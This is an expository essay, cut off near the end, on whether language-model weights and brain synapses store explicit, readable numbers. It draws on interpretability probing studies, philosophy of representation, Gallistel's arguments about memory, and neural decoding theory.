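# Whether neural network weights store explicit, readable numbers and facts

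## What it means for a weight to store a value

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through long chains of multiplication and addition. The programmer chooses the pattern of these operations, but training sets most of the numbers used in them. Training starts from random values and adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs are right on a large set of examples. These numbers are the network's weights, or parameters, and each one scales one signal passing from one part of the network to another. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. The larger ones have many billions of weights.

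A language model can state facts. For example, when asked what year the philosopher Karl Popper was born, Meta's Llama 2 correctly answers 1902. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) uses this example throughout. When the model is switched off, only a file of weights and a short program for multiplying them remain on the disk. The version that gave this answer has about thirteen billion weights, and nobody typed 1902 into the file. Neither the question nor the program contains the year, so the answer must somehow depend on the weights, but this doesn't tell us where the year is.

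When a network has learned the year of an event, a few weights may store that year in a form that someone could look up, as in a printed table. Or learning it may have slightly changed millions of weights that also serve thousands of other facts, so that the year appears only when the whole network runs on the right question. The difference matters to anyone who wants to inspect what a model has learned or correct one wrong date in it. There is an older, related dispute about brains, in which the neuroscientist C. R. Gallistel has argued that the connections between nerve cells cannot hold readable numbers at all.

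### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer as a series of parts that read from and add to a running vector, or list of numbers. Text is first split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model has one row of weights for every token in its vocabulary, stored in a large grid called the embedding table. Each token in the input selects its row, which becomes the starting vector at that position in the text. In the thirteen-billion-weight Llama 2, this vector has 5,120 numbers. The vector is called the residual stream because each layer computes something from it and adds the result to what is already there.

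Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP layer. Attention moves information between positions. An attention head compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at earlier ones, gives each earlier position a share, and adds in a mixture of their contents according to those shares. This is how something about the name "Karl Popper" can reach the end of the question, where the model has to produce its answer. The MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a first matrix (a grid of weights), applies a simple nonlinear function *g* to each number that comes out, and multiplies by a second matrix. Written out unit by unit, the result is

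MLP(x) = n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + … + nₘvₘ, where nᵢ = g(x · kᵢ).

Here x is the incoming vector, kᵢ is a column of the first matrix and vᵢ is a row of the second. The product x · kᵢ is large when x resembles the pattern kᵢ, and the unit, or neuron, then adds a multiple of vᵢ to the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues note that researchers have compared this to a memory that returns a value when given a key. It is an obvious place to look for Popper's year, though the formula doesn't require one neuron to correspond to one fact. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to pick the next token.

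The kᵢ and vᵢ are weights, which are the same for every question and remain on disk when the model is switched off. The vector x, the numbers nᵢ and everything else the network computes from a particular input are activations, which exist only while the network is processing that input. If an analyst can read 1902 from a vector in the residual stream, this shows that the weights can *produce* the year in readable form when the input includes "Karl Popper". It doesn't show where the year is in the switched-off model, or that the weights *hold* it in readable form, which is a stronger claim.

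The embedding table is a borderline case. Its rows are weights, but each row is copied unchanged into the residual stream, so anything readable from the activation at that point is also readable from the weights. This does not help much with Karl Popper, because his name takes up at least two tokens and the row for "Karl" is also used for Karl Marx.

### Compact, distributed and superposed storage

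Suppose an engineer had to store the number 1902 in a memory made of many small elements. A compact code uses few elements for each value. Binary notation writes 1902 as 11101101110, which takes eleven two-state elements. Changing any of them changes the number, and flipping the leftmost one turns 1902 into 878.

A distributed code spreads each value over many elements. For example, a hundred elements with numbers scattered between 1850 and 1950 could store the year 1902 as their average. No single element is enough to determine the year, and losing any one of them shifts the average by about half a year at most. The drawback is that storing one number takes a hundred elements.

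Superposition stores several items in the same elements. Suppose two elements store the birth years of Popper and the actress Nina Foch, who was born in 1924. The first holds the sum of the two years, 3,826, and the second holds the difference, 22, so neither element holds a birth year. Subtracting the difference from the sum and halving the result gives Popper's year, while adding the two and halving gives Foch's. Adding 2 to the sum alone moves both birth years forward by one. To change only Popper's, an editor has to change both elements by equal and opposite amounts. With thousands of people stored in the same elements, the right amounts are no longer obvious.

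The philosopher Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, distinguishes distribution from superposition, which are easily confused. A distributed pattern extends over many elements but can still represent only one content, and it then behaves much like a large ordinary symbol. In superposition, the same elements represent several contents at once. Steiner takes the connection weights of neural networks as the standard case of complete overlap, in which one physical structure stores many pieces of knowledge, none of which the network is currently using.

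### What makes stored information explicit

One tradition defines explicit storage by its structure. In the usual version, given by O'Brien and Opie (1999) in *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience*, a device represents information explicitly when a physically discrete object encodes each distinct item. Information is nonexplicit when it exists only as a disposition of the device or as part of its basic operations. The philosopher Jerry Fodor also required the object to be a symbol whose own form carries the content, as the numeral 1902 does on a page. By this standard, a network that relies on superposition contains no explicit facts, even if it can answer many questions.

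The cognitive scientist David Kirsh proposed instead to measure explicitness by the work needed to use the information. *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (Kirsh, 1990) treats computation as the process of making implicit information explicit. "The cube root of 125" and "5" refer to the same number, but someone who reads the longer expression still has to work it out. In a later encyclopedia entry, Kirsh ties the degree of explicitness to the amount of computation needed to recover or use the information. He adds that when this amount is prohibitive, the system does not necessarily represent the information at all, even implicitly. On this account, explicitness also depends on the reader, because someone who has memorised the cubes can recall the root of 125 without calculating it.

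Printed words have a definite place, keep their meaning when moved, mean something definite, and can be understood without translation by anyone who knows the language. According to Steiner, Kirsh thought it a mistake to apply these properties directly to the mind, and proposed conditions about use instead. A process must be able to separate the symbols easily, identify them trivially, and read them in constant time, meaning a time that does not grow with the size of the problem. What a symbol explicitly encodes then depends on the processes it sets off within that time. Taken literally, the constant-time condition would exclude a good deal of plain English, because long sentences take longer to parse than short ones. It seems more sensible to treat constant time as one end of a scale.

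The two accounts disagree sharply about the store that contains Popper and Foch. Recovering Popper's year from it takes only one subtraction and one halving, so on Kirsh's measure the year is nearly as explicit as a numeral. On the structural view the year is not explicit at all, because no object in the store stands for 1902.

Steiner rejects both. Against the structural view, he argues that brains do not appear to contain the stable, discrete, single-purpose symbols it requires, and that what a network has stored in its connections can steer its behaviour without being in symbolic form. Against Kirsh and the philosophers Andy Clark and Hugh Clapin, who hold similar views, he argues that ease of access describes what the system can do, whereas the question was about the thing that carries the information. The access view would treat information confined to one specialised module as not explicit,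 though the module may hold it in a distinct form. It would also treat knowledge stored in the weights as explicit because the system could unfold it quickly, and so it confuses what the system can access with what it is accessing. Steiner proposes instead that a system represents a content explicitly at a given time when it contains, at that time, a distinct physical structure whose function is to carry that content. The structure may share parts with others, but if they overlap completely, the content is not explicit, because nobody could assign the structure a single meaning. He concludes that contents in connection weights are generally not explicit.

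The point about accessible and accessed information is a good one, and for a transformer it is close to the difference between weights and activations. But we can still measure explicitness by the computation needed to recover a value, as long as we measure it separately for weights and activations, since recovering 1902 from each takes a different amount. The problem with modules is also smaller once we specify who or what is recovering the value. The structural view has a harder problem. O'Brien and Opie count patterns of activation as explicit and patterns of weights as inexplicit. Clapin (1999), in *What, exactly, is explicitness?*, replied that nobody can tell which patterns are explicit without appealing to the processes that operate on them. A row of numbers is a symbol only if some process uses it as one. The working definition here is therefore a slightly looser version of Kirsh's: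 a value is explicit when a short, fixed computation recovers it, and implied when it follows from what the network has stored but takes more computation to recover.

A value can be implied in this sense without being stored even once. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compares two ways of inferring the present year from a model. The estimate based on the model's choice of verb tense falls within ten months of the end of its training data. The estimates based on its answers about when recurring events last took place, covering eighteen facts, vary widely and fall well short of that date in every model. If a single stored entry for "the current year" fed both kinds of answer, they should have agreed. The evidence is not conclusive, because the second method also depends on how accurately the model recalls particular events.

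### Two readers and four tests

How hard a stored value is to read depends on whether the network itself or an outside analyst is reading it. Training has fitted the network's later layers to the format of the earlier layers' output, but they have only a fixed number of multiplications in which to use it. An analyst can copy the weights, run the network as often as she likes and fit statistical models to its internal vectors, but she doesn't know the format at the start. A value that the next layer could use in one step might therefore still look like noise to her.

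An analyst can sometimes get information out of a network's activations that the network fails to put into its output. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three language models about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or whom a person married, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They then trained a linear classifier, essentially a weighted sum, to judge from a model's internal activations whether a proposed answer was correct. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs, one right answer and one wrong, in which a method scored the right one higher. The classifier beat every score they computed from the models' output probabilities, by 40 per cent on average, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. In 9 per cent of the questions, it ranked the true answer above all the wrong ones even though the model had not produced that answer once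 in 1,000 attempts. In those cases, however, the researchers supplied the true answer and the classifier only had to recognise it, which falls well short of reading an unknown name out of the network.

Someone who claims that a network stores a value may mean that the value can be recovered, that recovering it takes little computation, that the network itself uses it, or that it can be changed without disturbing other values.

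Being able to recover a value from a network is, on its own, very weak evidence that the network stores it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows, under a mild assumption, that a language model's internal vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence does. The same reasoning applies to Karl Popper's birth year. If every question produces distinct activations, an analyst can "recover" 1902 from the activations for "When was Karl Popper born?" by identifying the question and looking up the answer in a biographical dictionary. Ease of extraction therefore has to be a separate test, because a method too simple to contain the dictionary must have found the year, or most of it, in the network. Heinzerling and Inui agree that what matters is how easily a feature can be extracted, but concede that there is no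 settled way to measure ease. For weights, a natural standard is the effort of running the model. If no other way of getting the year out of the file is easier than running the model and asking, the file does not hold the year explicitly for the analyst.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives a philosophical account of the requirement of use. On this account, an internal state represents something if it carries information about it, if the system can exploit that information, if doing so enables reliable behaviour concerning the thing, and if the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. A map of Toronto, for example, carries information about the streets and also about the ink the printer had in stock. A traveller uses only the information about the streets, so for the traveller the map represents only the streets. Researchers can test for representation in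 a network by altering the state and seeing whether the behaviour changes as expected from its supposed content.

Separate change is the requirement that one stored value can be changed without altering the others. A printed table meets it because each value has its own entry. A store that holds two values as their sum and difference fails it, because changing the sum or the difference alone changes both values. The requirement concerns how values are laid out, and a value can fail it but meet all the other requirements.

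Popper's year of birth comes close to being stored as a readable number. Heinzerling and Inui asked Llama 2 for the birth years of 1,000 well-known people and recorded the 5,120 activations at the last token of each name, about a third of the way up the network. They then fitted a regression to predict the year the model would give. Seven weighted sums of the activations were enough for an R² of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The same procedure with shuffled years found no relationship. The year can therefore be recovered from a few weighted sums, though ideally a single number would need only one.

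To test whether the model uses the directions they had found, they pushed the activations along one of them in eighty small steps while the model was answering. The answer for Popper's year of birth moved from 1902 through 1929 and 1957 to 2012. Across 100 people not used in the regression, the size of the push and the year in the answer had a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean that the year always rises with the push. But the same push also moved the answers about when these people died, with a correlation of 0.68. Averaged over all the properties they tried, the effect was 0.85 on the intended property and 0.58 on the others. In a smaller version of the model, the two figures were closer, at 0.65 and 0.53. Some of this side effect may be appropriate, since a man born in 1957 cannot have died in 1950, and a model that kept its dates consistent would have to shift both. Heinzerling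 and Inui also suggest that the smaller model may have a common scale from small to large, which it converts into years, metres or inhabitants depending on the question. Either way, the birth year is not a separate entry that one can overwrite without changing anything else.

All of these measurements are of activations, taken while the model was processing Popper's name. They don't show which of the thirteen billion weights put the year in those activations, or whether anyone could have found the year in the weights before running the model.

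## The argument from neuroscience that synaptic weights cannot hold readable numbers

Neuroscientists face the same question about brains. Nerve cells meet at junctions called synapses, where a signal in one cell changes the electrical state of the next. Experience can make a synapse stronger or weaker, and most neuroscientists think that memories consist of such changes. Their models usually describe each synapse by one number, a weight that multiplies the incoming signal, and the weights in artificial neural networks are based on these models. C. R. Gallistel doubts that memories consist of changes in synaptic strength, because he thinks synaptic strengths could not hold the numbers that animals evidently remember. If he were right about weights in general, searching a language model's weights for Karl Popper's year of birth would be pointless.

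### Remembered numbers

A desert ant may wander for more than an hour looking for food and then run straight back to its nest. It navigates by dead reckoning, adding the length and direction of every step to a running total that gives its present position. Gallistel points out in *The physical basis of memory* (2021) that when the ant finds food, it has to copy this total into memory as the food's location and reverse it to get its course home. Honeybees can fly to a food source days after learning its distance and direction from another bee's dance. Similarly, people deciding whether there is time to collect the dry cleaning on the way to the preschool add up remembered driving and waiting times that they didn't store with that errand in mind.

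In *The Coding Question* (2017), Gallistel gives the example of a bee that has been feeding at one place and, in the hive, has watched dances indicating another. When it finds no nectar at its usual place, it may fly directly from there to the other one. If the hive is at (0, 0) and the two places are at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), the course is (x₂ − x₁, y₂ − y₁). Neither the dances nor the bee's flights from the hive supplied this course. Gallistel takes this as evidence that brains add, subtract and multiply stored numbers, and invites anyone who knows another way to find the course to explain it.

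An association between two things is not enough to store a fact or a number. Gallistel's example is a link that researchers have recorded in a patient's brain between two celebrities, JA and BP. Somebody who has never heard of them learns nothing from the link, which would fit equally well if JA were a town near BP or a solvent for it. The link doesn't contain the fact that JA is the former wife of BP, from which many other things follow. In the standard account, a synapse grows stronger when the cells on both sides of it fire together, so it records at most that two things go together. That is not enough for an ant, which needs to know the distance and direction to its nest.

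A memory that stores a distance needs a code, a rule that relates every value to a physical state. Gallistel requires the rule to work in reverse too, so that whatever reads the state can recover the value. He also distinguishes symbols, which carry information forward in time, from signals, which carry it from one place to another. The firing of nerve cells is a signal. Some cells in a rat's brain fire when the animal is in a particular spot. For Gallistel, treating that firing as the rat's memory of the place is like mistaking the lights in a phone's screen for the phone's memory. Activations differ from weights in much the same way, and when Heinzerling and Inui found Karl Popper's birth year in the residual stream of Llama 2, they were reading activations rather than weights.

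### The product of weight and rate

In the standard model, the effect of a synapse on the receiving cell is w × r, where w is the strength of the synapse and r is the rate at which signals arrive. Suppose w stores a distance and the product is 28. The distance could be 7, with a rate of 4, or 14, with a rate of 2. Only the product reaches the receiving cell, so nothing there can determine w. Gallistel concludes that synapses in these models do not store information in any form that a brain could read.

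The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the receiving side has no independent knowledge of r. If r is always 1 when something consults the synapse, the product is simply w. Language models depend on exactly this arrangement. On paper, a model looks up a token in the embedding table by multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, a list of numbers with a 1 in the place belonging to that token and 0 everywhere else. If W is the table and x is the one-hot vector, the jth number that comes out is

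yⱼ = x₁W₁ⱼ + x₂W₂ⱼ + … + xₙWₙⱼ.

When the token is number i, every term except one is zero and yⱼ = Wᵢⱼ, so the multiplication gives the same result as copying row i of W. Gallistel's problem therefore comes from not knowing the inputs, and it cannot show that weights in general are unreadable.

Even when the input is unknown, less information is lost than the example suggests. Suppose that one incoming cell has synapses of strength 6 and 3 on two receiving cells, and the results are 24 and 12. Someone who sees only the results can't work out either strength, but can tell that the first is twice the second. In an MLP layer, the activation nᵢ multiplies every number in the row vᵢ, so a value stored in the proportions between those numbers is preserved for any nonzero nᵢ. In practice, many neurons add their rows to the same vector at once, which makes the proportions hard to recover unless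 the rows point in sufficiently different directions.

The embedding table still falls well short of the memory that Gallistel has in mind. An ant stores the location of food after one visit, but an embedding row is built up through many small adjustments during training and then stays fixed. This difference comes more from how people train language models than from the weights themselves, since adding the right numbers to one row would write a new value in a single step and leave the other rows unchanged. The token also determines which row is used, so the model cannot put a new date in a spare row and come back for it later. Finally, the rest of the network has to be able to calculate with a stored value, not just read it, and do so in combinations that nobody foresaw, as with the dry cleaning.

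A transformer can hold readable information temporarily in its activations. When a date appears early in a text, attention heads can retrieve it from any later position, even if the date never appeared in training, but the stored information is lost when the run ends. Engineers have also attached separate memories to neural networks, and Gallistel cites one such proposal as a sign that weights alone are not enough.

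### Addresses, contents and keys

Gallistel argues that a memory mechanism should keep its state for a long time, use almost no energy, fit many bits into very little space, and represent both tiny and huge quantities. An animal may have to remember a probability well below one as well as a journey of thousands of kilometres. He also argues that the brain should be able to retrieve a value quickly from its location.

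A computer looks up a stored value by its address, which need not contain any information about the value. Gallistel contrasts this with auto-associative networks, which restore a whole pattern from part of it, such as a face from its upper half. Their memory is content-addressable, because the request has to include some of the stored content. This is a problem for arithmetic, since a bee looking up the distance to a flower patch probably can't supply part of that distance.

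But an associative memory can also pair a value with a key that has nothing in common with it. The two-element store that held the birth years of Popper and Nina Foch works this way. Give Popper the key (1, 1) and Foch the key (1, −1), multiply each year by its key, and add the results:

1902 × (1, 1) + 1924 × (1, −1) = (3826, −22).

These are the same two numbers as before, apart from the minus sign. Multiplying each stored number by the matching number in a person's key, adding the results and halving the total gives that person's year. Neither key contains any part of a year, so each works as an address, even though the store has no separate place for either person. The years come out exactly because the keys are at right angles to each other. Keys that overlap mix some of one person's year into the other's, which limits how much such a memory can hold.

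It is less clear whether a key can do everything an address can. A computer can store an address as data, called a pointer, and follow it to another location. In principle, an associative memory can do this too. The value paired with "author of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*" could be Popper's key, and presenting that key to the memory would then return his birth year, 1902. People who think associative memory is sufficient conclude that a pointer is just another pattern. Sceptics answer that something has to make a new key for each new memory, link the two, often after a single experience, and follow the keys that the memory returns. Some artificial networks have mechanisms for this, but there is very little evidence about how a brain would do it.

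This objection seems fair, but it is narrower than Gallistel's. It assumes that connection strengths could hold the values and concerns how the brain manages the keys. In a language model, training produces both keys and values, and the finished model cannot add more of either to its weights.

### How finely a synapse could store a number

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how many different strengths a synapse can have. They reconstructed a block of rat hippocampus about six micrometres across from electron microscope images and measured the spines, the small bulbs on which these synapses sit. A spine with a larger head tends to have a stronger synapse. Occasionally one incoming fibre makes two synapses on the same branch of a cell. Both synapses have the same history of activity, so any difference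 in their sizes shows how imprecisely the brain sets them.

There were seventeen such pairs, including seven from two other animals, and the heads in each pair were almost the same size. Sizes within a pair typically varied by 8.3 per cent, while the largest heads in the sample had about sixty times the volume of the smallest. An ideal observer could distinguish 26 sizes over that range if it had to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69 per cent of the time, so one synapse could hold about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26). Three synapses would then be enough to store the number 1902. However, seventeen pairs is a small sample, and the 8.3 per cent figure leaves out an unusual group of three synapses whose sizes differed more.

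Gallistel calls the finding important but asks how anything in the brain could read those 4.7 bits, since only w × r reaches the receiving cell. The researchers read them with an electron microscope. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* makes the same distinction more generally. An observer with direct access to the synapses could easily extract everything in them, but what matters for a brain is how much the network can store and then safely retrieve through the firing of its cells.

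A single spike, the brief pulse by which a nerve cell signals, might seem to solve this, since it is a known input of 1. But synapses are unreliable and often release no transmitter when a spike arrives. Bartol and colleagues calculate that averaging this randomness down to a relative variation of CV takes

n = (1 − p) / (p × CV²)

spikes, where p is the probability of release. With p = 0.1 and a CV of 0.083, n is 1,306, which takes about 22 minutes at one spike per second. With p = 0.5 it is 145 spikes, or about two and a half minutes. They used the formula to work out how long the brain must average its signals to *set* a synapse so precisely. It should apply equally to a cell that tried to estimate the release probability by counting, so a finely graded strength would also be slow to read. The weights in a language model have no such noise. The network gets the same number every time,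 and an analyst can copy it from the file.

### A duration stored inside one cell

Gallistel's best evidence that the numbers are stored somewhere other than in the strengths of synapses comes from how animals learn to time a blink. When a tone regularly comes a fixed fraction of a second before a puff of air to the eye, an animal learns to blink just before the puff. The timing depends on Purkinje cells, large cells in the cerebellum that normally fire constantly and so hold back the blink. A well-timed pause in their firing lets the eyelid close.

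The usual explanation is that the pattern of weights stores the timing. After the tone, different input fibres become active at different moments, and learning weakens the synapses that are active just before the puff. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (Gershman, 2022) describes a 2014 experiment by Johansson and colleagues that removed this possibility. They disconnected the forebrains of ferrets and used electrodes in place of the tone and the puff. One electrode stimulated a set of parallel fibres, which connect directly to the Purkinje cell, every ten milliseconds for 200 to 800 milliseconds. Another then stimulated the climbing fibre, which normally carries the signal from the puff. The same parallel fibres were active throughout, so none of them marked a particular moment.

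After 30 to more than 200 pairings, stimulating the parallel fibres made the cell stop firing. The pause lasted only as long as the interval used in training, regardless of how long the stimulation went on. In the standard model, a change in the synaptic strength w cannot explain this, because with a constant input rate r, the product of w and r is also constant and can't end a pause on time. *Encoding Temporal Features of Skilled Movements* reports that the cell also kept its timing when the researchers blocked the inhibitory cells nearby. The interval therefore seems to be stored inside the Purkinje cell itself. Gershman adds that in later work such cells learned more than one interval.

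This is good evidence that at least one number in a brain is not a synaptic weight, but much weaker evidence for a general-purpose memory. The cell could have learned the interval by adjusting the speed of a single chemical process, and the experiment does not show that other cells could retrieve the interval and use it in a different calculation. No one has found the molecule that stores the interval, though Gallistel places it somewhere in the chain of reactions between a receptor called mGlu7 and a potassium channel that suppresses firing. *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses* (Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues, 2021) proposes a mechanism that would store the memory in the synapse, but not in its strength. *Cerebellar Time and Relative Time* still lists both timed patterns in the input fibres and the Purkinje pause among the ways the cerebellum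 keeps time, so an intact animal may use both.

For now, researchers infer the interval from the length of the pause, which the cell produces when it is active. They are in much the same position as someone who can get a language model to output 1902 but can't find that number in its weight file.

### Dead reckoning with ordinary nerve cells

The ant's running total is a harder test, because it changes at every step. In their 2009 book *Memory and the Computational Brain*, Gallistel and Adam King argue that neuroscientists have widely proposed only one mechanism for holding such a total, a loop of cells that keep passing activity around, and that real cells could not make it work. If each pass multiplies the activity by 0.99 instead of exactly 1, and there are ten passes a second, only 37 per cent of the value remains after ten seconds. With 1.01, it grows to 2.7 times its correct size. One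 of the seven large arrays in the model they examine also has more than two billion connections, while an ant has only some hundreds of thousands of nerve cells.

Mole (2014), in *Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant*, replies with a model by Bernardet and colleagues that has only 5,151 neurons. The model divides the compass into thirty-six directions and gives each one a column of a hundred memory cells. While the ant moves in a given direction, each signal to the matching column has a 5 per cent chance of switching on any particular cell, which then stays on, so the number of active cells in a column gives the distance travelled in that direction. A later stage combines the columns, counting neighbouring directions positively and opposite ones negatively, and the most active output cell gives the direction of the whole journey. On the recorded paths of real ants, the model's error was around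 20 degrees, about the same as the ants' own error.

Real cells keep firing like this for tens of seconds at most, but ants travel for tens of minutes, so Mole adds loops to the model. Gallistel and King's objection does not apply to these loops because each memory cell is either on or off. A signal that has weakened slightly still switches the next cell fully on, so the error does not build up.

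This is a good answer to the claim that nothing in current neuroscience could do the job, although the memory would fill up on a long journey. If each signal switches on 5 per cent of the cells that are still off, half the column is on after fourteen signals, and the count then grows more and more slowly. A lower percentage and more cells would help. But the reply does not support the idea that weights store the number. The connections in this model never change, and the total is an activation, held entirely in the activity of the memory cells. Such a memory would not help a bee that flies to a food source days after the dance. Mole limits the claim to dead reckoning and thinks that Gallistel must be right about more sophisticated cognition.

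### Synapses, molecules or both

Gallistel's preferred store is a molecule inside the cell, perhaps RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. Each unit added to an RNA chain stores two bits and uses one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, whereas a single spike uses about a hundred million ATP molecules. Gallistel estimates that an ant could store its position for fewer than 100 molecules of ATP, but that seems to cover writing the position only once. By his count, the ant takes about a million steps in an hour, or nearly 280 a second, and each step changes the position. The range he wants requires chains of eleven units. At the fastest rate he gives, a hundred units a second, a cell could build only about nine such chains a second, so it would have to edit existing chains instead, and he doesn't describe how.

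Gershman reviews other evidence that memories outlast synapses. In the auditory cortex, new spines replace most of the old ones within three weeks. Hibernating ground squirrels lose 50 to 65 per cent of their synapses but seem to retain some of what they learned. Flatworms reportedly remember their training after growing new heads, though this is controversial. In one rodent experiment, a drug that blocks the strengthening of synapses caused amnesia for a frightening event, but the fear came back when researchers directly stimulated the cells active during training. Gershman thinks existing models of synaptic memory can account for ordinary turnover, but not easily for the more drastic cases.

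Some evidence does suggest that synapses store memories. Researchers have created a fear memory, switched it off and restored it by strengthening and weakening particular synapses. Gershman replies that the animal may need those synapses to express the memory even if the memory is stored elsewhere.

Gershman's own theory gives synapses and molecules different jobs. It separates a generative model, which describes how hidden causes produce what an animal senses, from an inference model, which works quickly in the opposite direction, from the senses to the probable causes. In the blinking experiment, the hidden quantity is the time at which the puff will arrive. Molecules would hold what the animal has learned about the world, such as the usual interval, and synapses would hold the settings of a fast procedure that turns a tone into an expectation. Learning adjusts both to reduce a single quantity,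 the free energy:

F = average of [log q(z, θ | x) − log p(x, z, θ)].

Here x is what the animal observes, z is the hidden causes, and θ is the parameters of the generative model p. The brain assigns approximate probabilities q to z and θ, and the average is over q. F is smallest when q matches the exact probabilities.

On this theory, synapses hold learned numbers that describe how to make inferences, while facts such as the distance to food are stored in molecules. The mathematics does not require this division. Gershman says that the two sets of parameters do not differ substantively as far as minimising free energy is concerned, and he assigns them to synapses and molecules on biological grounds. In machine learning, programmers often build both models as neural networks and store both sets of parameters as weights. A language model has no molecular store, so whatever it retains of either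 kind must be in its weights.

Most neuroscientists still favour synapses. Gallistel and King objected that a synapse is too large to be the basic unit of memory, since each one requires two cells and many molecules. *The Synaptic Theory of Memory* counters that this is an advantage, because a memory that links two things needs something that links the cells representing them. This is a reasonable defence of synapses as a store of associations, but it does not explain how they would store a distance.

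In a more recent review, *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026) find strong evidence that changes in synapses cause learned behaviour, but regard the claim that synaptic strengths are the only store as unproven. They consider the Purkinje result incompatible with that claim and think the evidence for molecular storage is growing. But the molecular mechanism still needs substantial validation, and attempts to transfer memories between animals, for example by injecting RNA, have worked only for simple kinds of memory. A memory could also lie in which cells connect to each other rather than in how strongly they connect, which could explain why the rodents' fear came back. Mace and colleagues suspect that brains use several kinds of storage, perhaps even for the same memory at different times. Nobody can yet read a remembered distance from any of them. Gallistel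 complains that nobody has proposed a code for numbers in synapses, and Gershman calls the missing code the major gap in the molecular account.

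## What different codes cost to decode

Even without knowing which code brains use for numbers, theorists can work out how hard any proposed code would be to read, and they have done this for many codes.

*What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location* (Fiete, Burak and Brookings, 2008) begins with ordinary ways of writing numbers. A tally represents 8 with eight ticks, so its length grows in proportion to the number. A decimal numeral needs only one more digit each time the range grows tenfold. Numbers could also have arbitrary names made of a few letters. Such names and decimal numerals are both combinatorial codes, the kind Gallistel prefers for their compactness, but telling which of two arbitrary names stands for the larger number requires a lookup table. An animal that compares distances or adds up its steps needs a code that supports those operations as well as representing many values.

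### The weighted sum as a standard

Crickets detect the air currents made by approaching predators. Four of the nerve cells involved each respond most strongly to wind from a different direction, and these directions are about 90 degrees apart. *Inference and Computation with Population Codes* (Pouget, Dayan and Zemel, 2003) describes a simple way to recover the wind's direction from the cells' activity. The method adds the cells' preferred directions as vectors, each weighted by that cell's activity. The sum points to within a few degrees of the true direction, even though the cells are noisy.

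This method consists of weighted sums, which neuroscientists generally treat as the standard of cheap decoding. Wohrer and Machens (2015), in *On the Number of Neurons and Time Scale of Integration*, write the standard model as

ŝ = a₀ + a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + a_N r_N.

Here rᵢ is the activity of cell i averaged over a short time, aᵢ is the weight given to that cell, and ŝ is the estimate. To answer a yes-or-no question, the reader compares ŝ with a cut-off. One reason to use this standard is that a nerve cell does something similar when it adds up its inputs, each scaled by the strength of a synapse, and fires if the total is high enough. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) describes a linear decoder, which uses weighted sums, as simple and biologically plausible. The standard suits transformers even better, because every neuron in an MLP layer starts by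 computing the weighted sum x · kᵢ.

Decoding with a weighted sum can still require many cells or a long averaging time, since increasing either can make the estimate more accurate. Wohrer and Machens point out that we can't tell from the accuracy of an animal's judgements how many cells its brain uses or how long it averages.

Pouget and colleagues also argue that brains almost never need to recover a value explicitly. To judge whether a line tilts slightly left or right of vertical, a brain can take a single weighted sum of its cells' activity without first working out the angle. The cell that responds most strongly to vertical lines gets a weight of zero, because a small tilt in either direction changes its activity by the same small amount. How much computation a code requires therefore depends on the question being answered.

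### Four codes for the numbers 0 to 999

Suppose a network has to represent a whole number n from 0 to 999, such as 372. It could use:

- a single magnitude, n/999, which runs from 0 to 1;
- a thousand one-hot units, of which only the unit for 372 is on;
- three groups of ten one-hot units, one group per digit, with 3, 7 and 2 switched on;
- points on three circles of period 10, 100 and 1,000, which takes six numbers.

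On a circle of period T, the number n is at the point (cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)). The last column of the table gives the typical error in recovering n with the best weighted sum when every element has random noise of 0.01. In a brain, this noise would be variation in cell firing, and in an artificial network it could be interference from other items stored in the same elements.

| Code | Elements | Odd or even? | Above 499? | Typical error in n |
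|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single magnitude | 1 | No weighted sum works | One cut-off | 10 |
| One-hot units | 1,000 | Weighted sum | Weighted sum | 91 |
| One-hot digits | 30 | Weighted sum | Weighted sum | 9 |
| Three circles | 6 | No weighted sum works | Weighted sum | 180 |

With the single magnitude, a cut-off halfway between 499 and 500 separates the numbers above 499 from the rest. Noise shifts the value a little but never turns 372 into 905. To recover n exactly, a reader has to keep the error below about 0.05 per cent of the range. Parity, whether a number is odd or even, is much harder to decode because odd and even numbers alternate. The best single cut-off classifies 501 of the 1,000 numbers correctly, barely better than guessing. A layer of simple threshold units could compute parity, but it would need 999 of them, one for each gap between neighbouring numbers.

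A one-hot code makes any yes-or-no question about n easy to answer with a weighted sum. For parity, the reader gives each odd unit a weight of 1 and each even unit a weight of 0. But these thousand weights amount to a lookup table. A linear probe trained on 900 of the numbers would learn nothing about the parity of the other 100, because their units were never on during training. The probe would also do equally well on the training numbers if an analyst had labelled them odd and even at random, so its success would not show that the code represents odd numbers alike. A weighted sum estimates n itself poorly because it adds up the noise of a thousand units. Picking the most active unit instead produces practically no errors at this noise level, but it is a nonlinear step.

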